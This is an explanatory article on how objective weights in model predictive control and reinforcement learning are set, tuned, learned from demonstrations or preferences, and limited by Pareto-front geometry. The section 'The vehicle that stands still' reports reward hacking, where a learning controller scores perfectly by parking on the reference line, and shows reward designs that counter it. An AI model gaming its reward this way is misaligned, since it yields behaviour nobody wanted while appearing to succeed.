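# Using Learned Models to Set Objective Weights in Autonomous Control

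## What does an objective weight do inside a controller?

A controller is the part of an automatic system that turns measurements into commands. In a self-driving car, it takes in the car's position and speed many times a second and sets the steering, throttle and brakes. The car usually has to meet several goals at once. Engineers usually combine them by expressing each goal as a quantity that should be small, multiplying each quantity by a number called a weight, and adding the results. The controller then computes the commands that make the total smallest. The weights determine how much of one goal the controller gives up for another. Engineers have traditionally picked the weights by hand and then kept them fixed. Researchers now also use neural networks and language models to pick them, in some designs while the machine is running. A learned model used this way affects the machine only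 through the weights.

A car may have to follow a given path, hold a speed of 20 m/s and ride smoothly. These goals hardly conflict on a straight road, but they do in a bend with a 50-metre radius. At 20 m/s, the tyres must supply a sideways acceleration of v²/R = 8 m/s², which is near the limit of ordinary tyres on dry asphalt and far more than most passengers would tolerate. Slowing to 15 m/s reduces this to 4.5 m/s², but the car is then 5 m/s below its target speed, and hard braking is itself unpleasant. Cutting the corner would make the turn gentler but take the car off its path. No command is best for all three goals, so the designer needs a rule for ranking the compromises.

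Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control for Autonomous*, used such a rule for a full-size passenger car that follows a racing line. Their cost contains the squared errors in position, heading and speed, together with the squared steering rate and the squared jerk, which is the rate at which the acceleration changes. Each of these quantities is an objective: something the controller tries to make small. A weight is the non-negative number that multiplies an objective, and the weighted sum (also called linear scalarisation) is the single cost that results from adding the weighted objectives. With three objectives it reads

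J = w₁ (path error)² + w₂ (speed error)² + w₃ (jerk)².

Some requirements should not be treated as terms in the weighted sum. A steering rack can turn only so far, however much jerk a sharper turn would avoid. A limit that every plan must respect is called a hard constraint. A soft constraint is a limit that a plan may violate, with a penalty added to the objective. Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz soften constraints in their car's controller with two penalties, one on the size of the violation and one on its square, which helps the numerical solver find a solution.

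### Planning, acting and planning again

Much of the research on learned weights concerns model predictive control (MPC), a method that optimises a plan over a short horizon, applies the plan's first input and then plans again. MPC grew out of the chemical industry of the 1970s, where Charles Cutler and Brian Ramaker of Shell Oil developed an early version for distillation columns. In *Linear quadratic and model predictive control*, lecture notes from the Swedish university KTH, Johansson (2018) counts more than 4,500 documented applications by 1999. Early controllers replanned every few minutes on a specialised computer, but inexpensive embedded hardware can now replan at millisecond intervals, fast enough to control a car.

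Johansson explains the method through a racing driver. Before the race the team's engineers have computed the ideal line through a sequence of corners, but then it rains, a slower car blocks the way and the tyres lose grip, so the driver has to keep revising the plan. An MPC controller goes through the same cycle:

1. It measures or estimates the current state, for example position, heading and speed.
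2. Using a model of the vehicle, it predicts where different sequences of inputs would take the car over the next few seconds, and a solver searches for the sequence with the lowest weighted sum among those that respect the hard constraints.
3. It applies the first input of that sequence and discards the rest.
4. It moves the horizon forward by one step and starts again from the new measurement.

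Written out, the problem in the second step is to choose inputs u₀, …, u_{N−1} that

minimise J = Σₖ Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(xₖ, uₖ), with k running from 0 to N−1,

subject to x₀ = the current state,

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ),

h(xₖ, uₖ) ≥ 0.

Here xₖ is the predicted state k steps ahead, N is the length of the horizon, each ℓᵢ is one objective, f is the model of the dynamics and h collects the hard constraints. Most designs also add a term penalizing the state at the end of the horizon. The weight vector w = (w₁, w₂, …) appears only in the first line. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (Zarrouki, Thobani et al., 2026) uses this form for a racing controller, with weights that are constant along each horizon but may change between planning steps.

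Because of this separation, new weights change which admissible plan minimizes the objective at a given moment, but not which plans are admissible. This protection is limited in two ways. First, weights influence where the car goes, and so which states it will have to plan from later. Zarrouki and colleagues (2024) warn that unsuitable weights can leave the control problem with no solution. Second, the penalty for violating a soft constraint is itself a weight in the objective, so a model that can change this penalty can loosen the limit. Whether a controller stays safe and stable while its weights keep changing is a separate question.

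### A one-dimensional example

The effect of a weight is easiest to see in a system with one state and one input. Let x be the distance from a target and u the correction made in one step, so that the next state is

x⁺ = x + u.

Let the cost be the sum of q x² + r u² over all future steps, where q is the weight on the error x and r is the weight on the effort u. There are no constraints for now.

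Suppose that the lowest achievable cost from state x is P x² for some number P. That cost has to equal the cost of the current step plus the lowest cost from wherever the step leads:

P x² = min over u of [ q x² + r u² + P (x + u)² ].

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives r u + P (x + u) = 0, and so

u = −K x, with K = P/(r + P).

Putting this u back into the equation leaves P² − qP − qr = 0, whose positive solution is

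P = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2.

The feedback gain K is the fraction of the remaining error that the controller removes at each step. Johansson solves a slightly more general version of the same problem. The table gives K for four pairs of weights, and the resulting total squared error and total squared input when the system starts at x = 1.

| q | r | P | K | Total squared error | Total squared input |
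|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.62 | 0.62 | 1.17 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.70 | 0.27 | 2.14 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1 | 10.92 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 10 | 16.18 | 0.62 | 1.17 | 0.45 |

With a gain of 0.92 the error falls from 1 to 0.08 in a single step. With a gain of 0.27 it falls to 0.73, then 0.53, then 0.39. The first and last rows describe the same behaviour, although every weight in the last row is ten times as large. Only the ratio matters, and the algebra confirms it: the formula for the gain simplifies to

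K = 2/(1 + √(1 + 4r/q)),

in which q and r occur only as r/q. Multiplying the whole cost by ten multiplies the cost of every plan by ten and leaves their order unchanged. A controller with five objectives therefore has four ratios to choose, not five independent weights. The prices on soft constraints count among the weights here. If an engineer multiplies all the other weights by ten and forgets those prices, breaking a limit becomes ten times cheaper relative to everything else.

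The formula is for an infinite horizon, whereas MPC plans over a finite one. In this example, the difference in gain shrinks quickly as the horizon grows. With q = r = 1 and a penalty of x² on the final state, the gain is 0.5 for a one-step horizon, 0.6 for two steps and 0.615 for three, compared with 0.618 for an infinite horizon.

A hard constraint can keep the weights from affecting the controller's first move. Suppose the input may not exceed 0.5 in size, and the system again starts at x = 1. Without the limit, the weights (1, 1) give a first input of −0.62 and the weights (10, 1) give −0.92. With the limit, both give −0.5, as does every other pair in which r is at most twice q.

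A soft version of the same limit gives an intermediate result, which depends on the form of the penalty. With q = r = 1, the first input is −0.52 if the penalty is 10 times the square of the violation, and −0.503 if it is 100 times the square. A squared penalty never removes the violation entirely, because a very small excess adds almost nothing to the objective. A penalty proportional to the violation does remove it entirely once the multiplier reaches about 0.62.

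### The set of best compromises

The last two columns of the table show the outcomes that the designer trades off. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available change improves one objective without worsening another, and the Pareto front is the set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes, plotted by their objective values. The three distinct outcomes in the table lie on the front, but the outcome of a controller with a gain of 1.2 does not. That controller overshoots the target at every step and ends with a total squared error of 1.04 and a total squared input of 1.50, both worse than with a gain of 0.92. No positive q and r produce a gain of 1.2, because the formula for K never exceeds 1.

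*Linear quadratic regulator*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Lall, shows the effect of the weights on a graph. Each achievable outcome is a point, with input cost on the horizontal axis and error cost on the vertical. Outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope is set by the ratio r/q. Minimising the weighted sum means sliding this line towards the origin until it just touches the edge of the achievable region. The controller delivers the outcome at the point of contact, which moves along the front as the ratio goes from zero to infinity. This works for problems with linear dynamics and squared costs, but some other fronts have stretches that no choice of weights can reach.

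The slope also gives the most literal meaning of a weight ratio, which is an exchange rate for small changes. At the outcome for (1, 10), a slightly more active controller would reduce the total squared error by about ten units for each extra unit of squared input. At the outcome for (1, 1), the rate is one for one. The ratio does not show the total amount of squared error or squared input.

A controller on the front can still behave badly, because the front includes only the objectives that someone specified. Johansson gives the example of a quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, whose controller penalizes vertical position error and control effort. As the weight on effort goes to zero, the best controller brings the position to its target in one step and holds it there at every later measurement, but the velocity, which is not penalized, alternates between two opposite values.

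### Units, scaling and importance

The effect of a weight depends on the units of the quantity it multiplies, so a weight of 10 beside a weight of 1 does not necessarily mean that the first objective is ten times as important. Suppose an engineer in the one-dimensional example records the error in centimetres instead of metres and leaves the input in metres. The squared error is then numerically 10,000 times as large. With both weights still at 1, the gain rises from 0.62 to 0.9999, and the controller tries to remove almost the whole error in one step. The engineer would have to set q to 0.0001 to restore the old behaviour. In a car, measuring speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second makes an unchanged weight on squared speed error about 13 times as strong, and measuring heading in degrees instead of radians makes an unchanged weight on squared heading error about 3,300 times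 as strong.

Even in fixed units, objectives can differ greatly in their usual size. Johansson designs a controller for a cart that balances a pendulum and has to move 0.2 metres within about a second. Starting from equal weights, he has to cut the weight on force to 0.0001 before the cart is fast enough. The force peaks at around 8 newtons, which is 64 when squared, while the squared distance is 0.04. The small weight mostly compensates for this difference, so it doesn't mean that force matters ten thousand times less than position.

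The usual remedy is to scale the quantities first. Johansson's procedure divides each quantity by the largest value the designer will accept, so that every term equals 1 at its own limit. If the largest acceptable errors for a car are 0.5 metres in path and 2 m/s in speed, equal priority means raw weights of 4 and 0.25 on the squared errors, a factor of sixteen apart. MathWorks' *Tune Weights*, a guide to the company's MPC software, likewise tells users to set a scale factor for every input and output before adjusting the weights, and to hold those factors constant afterwards. It suggests output weights ranging roughly from 0.05, where a large error is acceptable, to 20, where the error should be small, with 1 for average priority.

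After scaling, a weight reflects priority more closely, but it still depends on the limits the designer chose. Halving the acceptable path error quadruples the raw weight even if the priority stays the same. Behaviour also does not change in proportion to a weight. In the one-dimensional example, lowering r/q from 10 to 1 raises the gain by 0.35, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 raises it by only about 0.07. Objectives can overlap as well: a car that points away from its path will soon leave it, so a weight on heading error also helps to limit path error. These effects matter for any learned model that outputs weights. A person or a language model that translates "comfort matters most" into numbers needs to know the units, the scaling and the range over which the weights have any effect.

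### Weights in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning arrives at a controller by trial and error. A policy, usually a neural network, maps what the system observes to an action. After each action the environment or a simulator returns a number, the reward, and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the return, in which later rewards commonly count for somewhat less. Training adjusts the policy so that the expected return goes up. A designer with several goals typically gives each its own term in the reward and multiplies each term by a weight, for instance

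reward = −(w₁ (path error)² + w₂ (speed error)² + w₃ (jerk)²).

Apart from the minus sign, this is the same weighted sum, so the same points about units and ratios apply. An MPC controller uses its weights every time it plans, so a new weight takes effect at the next step. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, uses the weights during training. Changing them afterwards doesn't affect the finished policy unless it is retrained or is a preference-conditioned policy, which takes the weights as an input.

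### Fixed or changing weights, and what the model outputs

The designer chooses static weights before operation and leaves them unchanged. Runtime weights may change while the system operates. The argument for runtime weights is that the best compromise depends on the situation. Zarrouki and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that a single fixed tuning will be too cautious in some conditions and too aggressive in others. Commercial software already supports runtime weights. MathWorks' *Tune Weights at Run Time* lists four kinds that a user can alter during operation: weights on outputs, inputs, changes in the inputs, and the violation of softened constraints. The exception is explicit MPC, which computes the control law for all states in advance, so a new weight would mean recomputing the entire law.

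A learned model in such a system can output either actions, which are steering and throttle commands sent directly to the vehicle, or weights, which an MPC controller uses to compute the steering and throttle. A model that outputs weights is a weight-setting model, and both of the racing studies train one by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a policy's output is called its "action", so in these studies the "action" is a set of weights, which the car never receives as a command. A bad steering command from the network reaches the wheels unless a separate safeguard stops it, whereas bad weights still go through the optimiser. If the optimisation problem has a solution, the resulting plan may be sluggish or jerky, but it respects the hard constraints, at least as far as the controller's model of the car is accurate.

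A weight-setting model also needs its own criterion, separate from the cost J, because it could make J small simply by choosing small weights. The 2026 study therefore trains its network on a performance measure computed from what the car actually did, not from what the controller predicted. Such a measure can include events that are hard to write into J, such as a collision or a failure to finish the lap.

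## How are fixed weights chosen, and how are they judged?

Choosing weights means solving one problem on top of another. At every step the controller minimises its weighted cost J with whatever weights it has. The designer judges the resulting behaviour over a whole lap or task by a performance measure, such as the lap time or the largest distance from the path, and changes the weights if the result is poor. *High-Dimensional Surrogate Modeling for Closed-Loop Learning of Neural-Network-Parameterized Model Predictive Control* (2025) contains a compact statement of the designer's problem. If θ stands for the weights and any other settings, and G(θ) for the measured cost of the run they produce, the designer wants

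θ* = the θ that minimises G(θ).

G has no formula. Each value requires a run on the real machine or in a detailed simulator, which is slow and often noisy.

The best weights for the controller can differ from the designer's true priorities, even if the designer can state those priorities exactly. *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (2021) examines which cost a robot's planner should minimise to achieve the lowest true cost, when the true cost is known. The two costs can differ because the planner looks only a short way ahead. Take the one-dimensional system x⁺ = x + u again, and let the true cost be the sum of x² + u² over all time. The best gain is 0.618, which gives a total cost of 1.618 from x = 1. A controller that plans one step ahead with the same weights, and a penalty of x² on the final state, has a gain of 0.5 and a true cost of 1.667. If the designer lowers its weight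 on effort from 1 to 0.618, the gain returns to 0.618 and the true cost to 1.618.

Tuning can also compensate for a term missing from the controller's cost function. In one simulation in *Policy Optimization with Differentiable MPC* (2026), the performance measure penalized energy use and the controller's cost function did not, yet the tuned controller came within 0.05% of the optimum. In a simulation of a racing car's steering, tuning cut the measured cost from 380 to 247. The best achievable trajectory had a cost of 210, but it was computed using information about the future that the controller lacked.

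### The performance measure has weights too

A performance measure that combines several quantities needs weights of its own. *Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Tuning of Torque-Level Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes an automatic search for a robot's MPC weights. The search scores each candidate on a mix of tracking cost and average solver time, with a weight of 0.8 on tracking. The designers chose 0.8 to put tracking first. The search finds good MPC weights for that choice, but it cannot determine whether 0.8 was right.

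Barbera, Artuñedo and Villagra (2026), in *Waypoints Matter*, show how much such a choice can hide. They studied a planner that generates candidate trajectories from the car's current state to target points along the road, and compared 449 ways of placing those points on five road maps. Each setting faced about 9,000 starting states per map and could generate 4,000 candidates from each. They ranked the settings by a score with hand-set weights:

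score = 0.70 f₁ + 0.20 f₂ + 0.08 f₃ + 0.02 f₄.

Here f₁ is the share of starting states with at least one valid trajectory, f₂ the share of candidates that are valid, f₃ the average trajectory length relative to a 60-metre horizon, and f₄ the variety of lengths. Reliability (f₁) gets the most weight because a planner that often finds no valid trajectory is unsafe. More valid candidates give the car a better selection, and longer trajectories mean less frequent replanning. Variety gets the least weight, partly because it conflicts with length. Barbera and his co-authors also ranked the settings under two other sets of weights.

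| Weights (%) | Top-ranked placement | Failed starting states, all maps | Average valid candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 20 / 8 / 2 | Denser before bends, 10 m nominal spacing | 348 | 684 |
| 90 / 8 / 1 / 1 | Denser before bends, 10 m nominal spacing, weaker response to curvature | 336 | 693 |
| 8 / 90 / 1 / 1 | Even spacing of 9.75 m | 434 | 711 |

Large spacing scored best with every set of weights tried, but the exact winning setting depends on the weights. Under the 70/20/8/2 score, the winner has more failures and fewer valid candidates than the setting in second place. It leads by 0.00003 because its trajectories are 34 centimetres longer on average and slightly more varied.

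The 70% weight on reliability also affects the score less than its size suggests. Failures are rare, at 348 in about 45,000 starting states, so f₁ barely changes from one setting to the next. A hundred extra failures lower the score by about 0.0016, which 31 extra valid candidates per starting state would offset. Among the evenly spaced settings, a spacing of 5.75 metres had the fewest failures, 331, but 8.25 metres scores higher despite having 371. Anyone who wanted reliability to decide the ranking would have to rescale f₁ or compare failures first. Barbera and colleagues list the manual weights as a limitation and suggest reporting the Pareto front instead.

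The same problem arises when the measures are kept separate. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles* (2026) compares a fixed controller with one that raises its weights on lateral and heading error before bends. The fixed controller averaged 20.1 m/s and 0.81 metres of deviation from the path, while the adaptive one averaged 18.2 m/s and 0.60 metres. The adaptive controller is better only for someone who would give up more than about 9 m/s of average speed to reduce average deviation by a metre. Someone who tunes the weights automatically still makes this judgement when choosing the measure that ranks them.

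### Hand tuning and Bryson's rule

Engineers tuning by hand run the controller, look at the result, change a weight and run it again. Bryson's rule gives them a starting point. It is the scaling by acceptable deviations from Johansson's procedure, written as a formula for the weights themselves. *Modeling and Simulation of an Active Car Suspension* (2025) uses it in this form:

weight on a quantity = 1 / (largest acceptable value of that quantity)².

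Hespanha calls Bryson's rule a simple choice in the textbook *Linear Systems*. The rule requires only a list of limits, but it treats all deviations at their limits as equally bad, and designers often disagree with that. *Implicit Predecessor-Based Region of Attraction Estimation and Robust Invariance Analysis* (2026) uses the rule as a starting point for the controller of a two-wheeled balancing robot. A limit of 10 degrees on one state gives a weight of 32.8 when the angle is in radians, and a limit of 2.5 volts on the input gives 0.16. The designers then multiplied the first weight by 50 and the second by 250, and divided the weight on another state by 10, so their adjustments span a factor of 2,500.

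An engineer cannot judge adjustments to the weights by the controller's own cost, because every choice of weights produces a controller that is optimal for those weights. *Multi-objective LQR with Optimum Weight Selection to Design FOPID Controllers* (2016) points out that the lowest cost for a given choice does not imply good behaviour over time. The engineer has to look at the system's response, which takes experience and many runs and leaves little record of why the final weights were chosen.

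### Searching with a simulator

A computer can try different weights instead, provided someone has written down the performance measure. The simplest method is a grid search. *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) reports a grid of three values for each of five weights in a steering controller at 15 m/s, which makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Six values per weight would make 7,776.

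*What is the Best Way to Optimally Parameterize the MPC Cost Function* (Stenger, Ritschel and colleagues, 2022) compared more sophisticated ways of choosing weights on a simulated car in town driving. The researchers reduced the controller's eleven weights to five unknowns by giving some weights a common value and fixing the weight on heading, since only the ratios between weights matter. They searched over the weights' exponents, from −3 to 4, because they expected a change from 1 to 10 to matter about as much as a change from 10 to 100. Each simulation took about 20 seconds and returned three results to minimise: the root-mean-square speed error, lateral error and acceleration.

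Bayesian optimisation is meant for trials as expensive as these. In its basic form it looks for a single best set of weights and works as follows:

1. Run the controller with a few weight sets, often random ones, and record the performance of each.
2. Fit a surrogate model to the results, usually a Gaussian process, which predicts the performance of untried weights and gives an uncertainty for each prediction.
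3. Choose the next weights by a rule that favours both good predictions and high uncertainty.
4. Run a full trial with those weights, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

*PRISM* (2026) applies this loop to a two-armed robot. It uses expected improvement as the rule in step 3 and keeps the best weights it has observed when the trials run out. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a new trial would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. Suppose the lowest cost so far is 10. One candidate has a predicted cost of 9.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has 10.5 with a standard deviation of 2. Their expected improvements are 0.50 and 0.57, so the search tries the second, although its cost will probably be above 10.

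A genetic algorithm needs no surrogate model. The one Stenger and his co-authors tested keeps 100 weight sets. It creates new sets by picking random points between two existing ones and adding random changes, simulates them, and keeps the best 100 of the old and new sets combined. Some weight sets make the car leave its lane, so they return no usable score. The genetic algorithm gives these sets an infinite penalty. The Bayesian search gives them a pessimistic prediction from its surrogate model, which steers it away from that region without creating a sudden jump in the data.

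Both methods searched for a whole Pareto front, from which an engineer could later pick a setting that felt neither too smooth nor too rough. Stenger and colleagues ran each method ten times. Bayesian optimisation found the best fronts up to about 290 simulations, and the genetic algorithm was ahead at about 950. Beyond roughly 1,430, random sampling had the best median result. Every method, including random sampling, soon did better than the grid. An elaborate search may therefore not be worth the effort when there are only five unknowns and the simulator is fast.

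Trials on a real vehicle are less common. *Bayesian Optimization Parameter Tuning Framework for a Lyapunov Based Path Following Controller* (2025) reports one that used the same tuning loop, but to tune four gains of a different type of controller rather than cost weights. Each lap took several minutes, and sensor drift and changing conditions affected the result. The search started from manually chosen gains and found its best ones on the 31st lap.

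Automated search has had mixed results against human tuning. *TurboMPC* (2026) reports that settings from a Bayesian search with more than 256 simulated trials made a real vehicle 2.44 m/s faster on average than hand-tuned settings. Part of the gain came from lower weights on following the reference commands, which allowed more aggressive driving. Zarrouki and colleagues (2024) ran 450 trials on their racing controller. The search saved labour, but its best compromise tracked the line and speed only about as well as a human expert's weights.

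### Inferring weights from demonstrations

If nobody can write down a satisfactory measure, a person can show the desired behaviour. Inverse optimal control looks for weights under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal, or nearly so. The one-dimensional system allows an exact answer. Solving the formula for the gain K for the weights gives

r/q = (1 − K)/K².

A person who removes 62% of the remaining error at each step behaves as if r/q = 1. Removing 27% corresponds to r/q = 10. The demonstration determines only this ratio, not the overall scale of the weights.

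Other demonstrations give less information about the weights. If the input is limited to 0.5, a first move of −0.5 from x = 1 fits any weight ratio up to 2. If a person overshoots with a gain of 1.2, no acceptable weights explain the behavior, and the data cannot show whether the person is clumsy or cares about something the cost omits.

Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, worked with much richer data. Ten pairs of people drove motorised single-seat vehicles side by side through an office corridor while holding a conversation, sometimes with cones in the way. The recordings add up to 409 minutes. Morales and Ferreri wanted a planner that keeps two such vehicles in a formation suited to talking. Its utility, which it tries to make large, is

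U = −Σ (wᵢ/σᵢ) · average of |fᵢ − fᵢ*(c)|.

Each fᵢ is a quantity such as speed or separation, σᵢ is a scale that makes the weights comparable, and fᵢ*(c) is the preferred value in context c. The context includes the curvature of the path and the distance to the nearest object. A bend lowers the preferred speed, and a nearby cone changes the preferred separation, but the weights wᵢ stay the same. One set of weights can therefore describe a pair both when they ride abreast and when they pass a cone in single file.

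To fit the weights, they took 900 recorded moments and let the planner generate its usual candidate manoeuvres for each. The candidate closest to what the driver did over the next three seconds counted as the driver's choice. Their model gives candidate i the probability

P(i) = exp(−w·fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−w·fⱼ),

where fᵢ is now the list of scaled deviations for that candidate. Low-cost candidates are likely, but the driver need not be perfect. The fit picks the non-negative weights that make the recorded choices most probable, with a small penalty on large weights.

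The fit was tested on each pair of drivers after leaving that pair out of the data. On a scale where 1 is first place among the candidates and 0.5 is chance, the driver's choice ranked at 0.898 on average, and between 0.848 and 0.934 for individual pairs. On the full data, the fitted weights gave the driver's choice a typical probability of 3.5%, compared with 2.3% for equal weights and 0.8% for chance. On the log-likelihood scale used for fitting, equal weights achieve about 70% of the fitted weights' improvement over chance. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the choice of terms, their scales and their preferred values.

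In simulation, the planner kept to the conversational formation for a clear corridor 81% of the time in one direction and 92% in the other, compared with 53% and 56% for the drivers. It matched the drivers' speed but not their positions. The drivers kept switching between a close diagonal formation and a wider side-by-side one. The planner had a single preferred separation, so it settled between the two, and no choice of weights would have made it switch as the drivers did.

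The demonstrations also don't show how fast the drivers would have liked to go, because the vehicles could not exceed 1.24 m/s. Morales and Ferreri changed several of the fitted weights by hand before using them, because a fit to single moments misses problems that build up over a run, such as the two vehicles swapping sides.

### Learning from choices between two options

People who cannot demonstrate a good ride can often say which of two rides they prefer. With two options, the formula above becomes the logistic choice model:

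P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(J_B − J_A)),

where J_A and J_B are the weighted costs of the two rides. Equal costs give a probability of one half. Suppose ride A has a scaled speed error of 0.5 and a jerk of 2, while ride B has a speed error of 1.5 and a jerk of 1. With both weights at 1, each ride costs 2.5 and P = 0.5. The passenger picks B, the smoother ride. One step of gradient ascent on the log-probability of that answer changes the weights by

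η · (1 − P) · (objectives of the rejected ride − objectives of the chosen ride).

With a step size η of 0.4, the weights change by 0.4 × 0.5 × (−1, 1) = (−0.2, 0.2), so the weight on speed error falls to 0.8 and the weight on jerk rises to 1.2. The cost function now gives 2.8 for ride A and 2.4 for ride B, and the predicted probability that the passenger chooses B is 0.60. If the passenger chooses B again, each weight changes by only 0.16, because the answer was less surprising. The arithmetic is the same whether a designer collects the answers in advance or a passenger gives them on the road.

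The method needs pairs of rides that differ on the objectives being weighted. If both rides use the same amount of energy, the answer does not change the weight on energy. Each answer carries at most one bit of information. Five objectives have four independent weight ratios, and distinguishing ten levels of each would take at least 14 answers, even if every question were ideal and every answer reliable.

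Here, the overall scale of the weights describes how consistently the person chooses, not how much anything matters to them. Weights of 8 and 12 rank all rides as 0.8 and 1.2 do, but they raise the probability of choosing B from 0.60 to 0.98. If some set of weights explains every answer, larger multiples of it always fit better, so the estimates grow without limit unless the fit penalises large weights, as Morales and Ferreri's does. A designer should fix the scale of such weights before putting them into a controller. Otherwise, a very consistent passenger's large weights would make the penalties for breaking soft constraints relatively small.

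### The vehicle that stands still

An optimiser will sacrifice anything the measure leaves out if doing so improves the score. If the measure contains only lateral error, a car parked on the reference line gets a perfect score and beats any moving car. Zarrouki and colleagues (2024) give this as an example of reward hacking, in which a learning system scores well through behaviour that nobody wanted.

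Their remedy is a reward with a single peak, where lateral error and speed error are both zero:

R = exp(−e_lat²/(2σ_lat²) − e_vel²/(2σ_vel²)),

with σ_lat = 0.1 metres and σ_vel = 0.5 m/s. A car that is 0.1 metres off the line and 0.2 m/s off the target speed earns about 0.56. The parked car earns less, but not quite nothing. The errors are capped at 0.4 metres and 1 m/s, so however far the parked car is below the target speed, it should still earn about 0.14, as much as a car driving at the right speed 0.2 metres off the line. The peak makes good driving the best option, while the cap leaves standing still better than driving badly.

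Stenger and his co-authors reject a weight set, however comfortable the ride, if the car fails to complete the lap or strays more than 1.5 metres from its path. Morales and Ferreri reward progress along the route, because standing still would satisfy all their other terms. They also drew a quarter of their samples from moments below 0.6 m/s, because the drivers were almost always at cruising speed and the fit would not have penalized stopping without slow examples.

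Some flaws are harder to spot in simulation than a vehicle standing still. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied eight simple checks to published reward functions and found flaws in nearly all of them. The checks also apply to cost functions and performance measures, so designers can use them before any search begins.

### When one fixed set is enough

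A fixed set of weights does not have to be ideal in every condition, because performance is often insensitive to moderate errors in the weights. In the one-dimensional example with a true cost of x² + u², the best ratio r/q is 1. A ratio of 3 raises the cost by 8% and a ratio of 1/3 raises it by 5%, while 10 raises it by 42% and 1/10 by 14%. One compromise ratio will do if the best ratios for town and motorway driving differ by a factor of two, but probably not if they differ by a factor of a hundred.

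Designers can test whether one set of weights is enough by tuning the weights separately for each condition and measuring how much worse a single compromise set performs. In 2024, Zarrouki and his co-authors tuned weights separately for bends and straights, and kept the results as a catalogue from which a network selects. Kostadinov and Scaramuzza (2020), in *Online Weight-adaptive Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, consider fixed, expert-chosen weights preferable in many drone applications, partly because experts take stability into account when choosing them. They warn, however, that one set may not suit very different trajectories. Before letting the weights vary, a designer can also try changing the preferred values, as the side-by-side planner does. For example, a car that should slow down for bends may only need a lower target speed there, with the same weight on speed error.

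## Which trade-offs can a weighted sum never reach?

Hand tuning, automatic search and fitting to demonstrations all look for the best weights for a given cost function. None of them can find an outcome that no weights produce, and some sensible compromises are outcomes of this kind. Suppose a delivery robot can take one of three routes, each with a time cost and a risk cost on comparable scales:

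- Route A costs (1, 9). It is quick but follows a busy road.
- Route B costs (6, 6).
- Route C costs (9, 1). It is a long detour along quiet paths.

All three routes are Pareto-optimal, because in any pair, each route is better on one objective and worse on the other. B suits a customer who wants both time and risk below 9, but no weights on those two objectives will make the robot choose it.

### What positive weights guarantee

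Minimising a weighted sum does at least rule out wasteful plans, provided every weight is above zero. Let Fᵢ(x) be the value of objective i under plan x, and let x* be a plan that minimises Σ wᵢFᵢ. If x* were not Pareto-optimal, some other plan x would have Fᵢ(x) ≤ Fᵢ(x*) for every i, with a strict inequality for at least one. Multiplying each inequality by its positive weight and adding them up gives

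Σ wᵢFᵢ(x) < Σ wᵢFᵢ(x*),

which contradicts the choice of x* as the minimiser. The proof makes no assumption about the dynamics, the constraints or the shape of the front.

The argument fails if a weight is zero. If we add a fourth route D with costs (1, 12) and put all the weight on time, A and D tie, and the planner may return D although A is safer and just as quick. D is only a weak Pareto minimum, which *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (Kaya and Maurer, 2023) defines as an outcome that no alternative improves in every objective at once. A weight of just 0.001 on risk would exclude D.

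The proof also assumes that the solver finds the global minimum. Solvers for nonlinear MPC usually search near the previous plan and may return a local minimum. The guarantee also covers only one plan over one horizon, whereas a drive is made up of the first inputs from many successive plans.

### Why some compromises have no weights

Let w be the weight on time and 1 − w the weight on risk. The three routes then cost

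A: 9 − 8w,  B: 6,  C: 1 + 8w.

The weighted sums for A and C always add up to 10, so the lower of the two is never more than 5. B's weighted sum is 6 at every weight, so the planner, which picks the lowest sum, never chooses B.

The sliding line from Lall's slides shows the reason on a graph with time on one axis and risk on the other. The straight segment from A to C passes through (5, 5), and B lies on the far side of it from the origin. A supporting line touches a set and leaves the whole set on one side. Such lines exist at A and C, but every downward-sloping line through B has A or C on the side nearer the origin, so the planner can always find a route with a lower weighted sum. If B were at (4.5, 4.5), it would lie on the near side of the segment and have the lowest weighted sum for every w between about 0.44 and 0.56.

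In *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search*, Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026) state that, for paths on a graph with any number of objectives, a weighted sum can select exactly the Pareto-optimal paths whose outcomes lie on the boundary of the convex hull. In two dimensions, the convex hull is the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around all the outcomes.

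When the problem is convex, a weighted sum can reach every Pareto-optimal outcome. If averaging the inputs of two admissible plans gives another admissible plan, and every objective is at most the average of its two original values, then the averaged plan is at least as good as the point halfway between the two outcomes. If the same holds for every other mixing proportion, the front cannot bulge away from the origin as it does at B. A standard theorem about convex sets then provides a supporting line at every point of the front, although at the ends the line may correspond to a zero weight.

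Linear MPC with the usual squared costs meets these conditions. Because the dynamics are linear, averaging two input sequences also averages the two trajectories. Squared errors and squared inputs are convex. If two plans both stay within a maximum input or a maximum distance from the path, so does their average. This is why changing the weight ratio in the one-dimensional example moves the controller along the whole front.

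In *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023) state that a weighted sum can reach every optimal trade-off if the objectives are convex and continuous. They also claim that a single non-convex objective always makes some trade-offs unreachable, which is too strong. Suppose a plan is a number t between 0 and 1, with objectives √t and (1 − √t)². The first objective is not convex, but the front is a convex curve, and weights can reach all of it. How the designer writes the objectives also affects which trade-offs are reachable. If the designer squares the costs of the three routes, they become (1, 81), (36, 36) and (81, 1), and B has the lowest weighted sum for w between about 0.44 and 0.56.

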